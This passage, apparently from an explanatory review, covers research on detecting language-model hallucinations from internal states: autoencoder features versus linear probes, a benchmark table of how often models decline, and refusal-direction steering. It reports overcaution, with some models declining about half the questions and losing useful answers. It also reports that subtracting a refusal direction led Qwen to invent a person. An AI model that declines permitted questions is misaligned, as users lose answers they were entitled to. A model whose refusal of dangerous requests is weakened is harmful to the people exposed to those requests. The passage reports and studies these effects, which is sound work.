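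Researchers disagreed about how far to generalise from such results. One commenter in the online discussion argued that when a simple method performs well, it shows a weakness of autoencoders, but also that the task was easier than it had seemed and that problems requiring inspection of a model's internals are rarer than people had hoped.

Some later work is more positive. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, started with 131,072 features in Gemma 2 9B and used a calculation similar to the logit lens to select the 100 that most favoured a wrong answer's token over the right one. They fitted a linear probe to these features and reported that it detected false answers better than existing methods, including on questions from a different collection. They tested only one model, so the result needs confirmation on others.

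The criticism weakens the case for using an autoencoder as the detector, but it does not overturn the finding about known and unknown names. Steering with the direction and removing it both changed the model's refusals, and those results hold regardless of how the researchers found the direction. A linear probe is probably the better first choice for a team that already has labelled examples. An autoencoder may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe can find only what its labels describe.

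### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question gives no false answers, so developers also have to count the useful answers lost when it declines. In *KGHaluBench*, three models declined about half the questions. In the last column below, missing facts count as wrong.

| Model | Questions declined | Answers about the wrong subject | Wrong facts in the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
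| GPT-oss-20B | 55.9% | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4% | 21.6% | 37.7% |

GPT-oss-20B declined to answer most often, but almost half of the answers it gave were about the wrong subject, so declining often did not make its remaining answers reliable. GPT-5 presumably knew more than GPT-5 mini, which would explain why it declined far less often yet had a similar rate of wrong subjects.

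The two mini models show the trade-off more clearly. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4.1 mini would describe the wrong subject about 215 times and the right one 781 times. GPT-5 mini would describe the wrong subject 39 times and the right one 465 times. The more cautious model gave almost two fewer right-subject answers for every wrong-subject answer it avoided. The models differ in other ways too, so caution may not explain the whole gap.

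Many of the refusals may have been correct, since random Wikidata entries include some very obscure ones. The benchmark does not test what a model would have answered if it had not declined. The scoring also rewards some caution. A model gets one point for declining, none for describing the wrong subject and up to three for correct facts, so answering scores better than declining only if the model would get more than one fact right on average. The newest models in the test date from August 2025, and later models may behave differently. Robertson and colleagues recommend that models that decline also tell the user where to find reliable information.

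Steering a model to decline less often can have side effects. Itai and colleagues also calculated a direction for refusing harmful requests and found that it partly overlaps with the one for missing knowledge. When they subtracted the refusal direction, Qwen invented an actress, Emily Lacey, for a film character it had previously said it could not recall. They warn that, conversely, trying to reduce unnecessary refusals might weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests.

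### Use in released products

Released models probably already depend on these signals indirectly. According to Ferrando and colleagues, Google's technical report on Gemma 2 states that training on examples of refusals improved factual accuracy. Steering results from Ferrando's team suggest that this training relies on recognition signals the model already had.

Developers could go further by adding a separate monitor that reads the signal during a conversation and blocks or flags doubtful answers. It is unclear whether any developer uses one in a released product, because the experiments described here took place in research settings and a company could run such a monitor on its servers without telling its users. The monitor can require little computation, since a linear probe needs only one multiplication per number in a state the model has already computed. But users of a closed model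 never receive that state, so only the developer can add the monitor or test how many false answers it catches.
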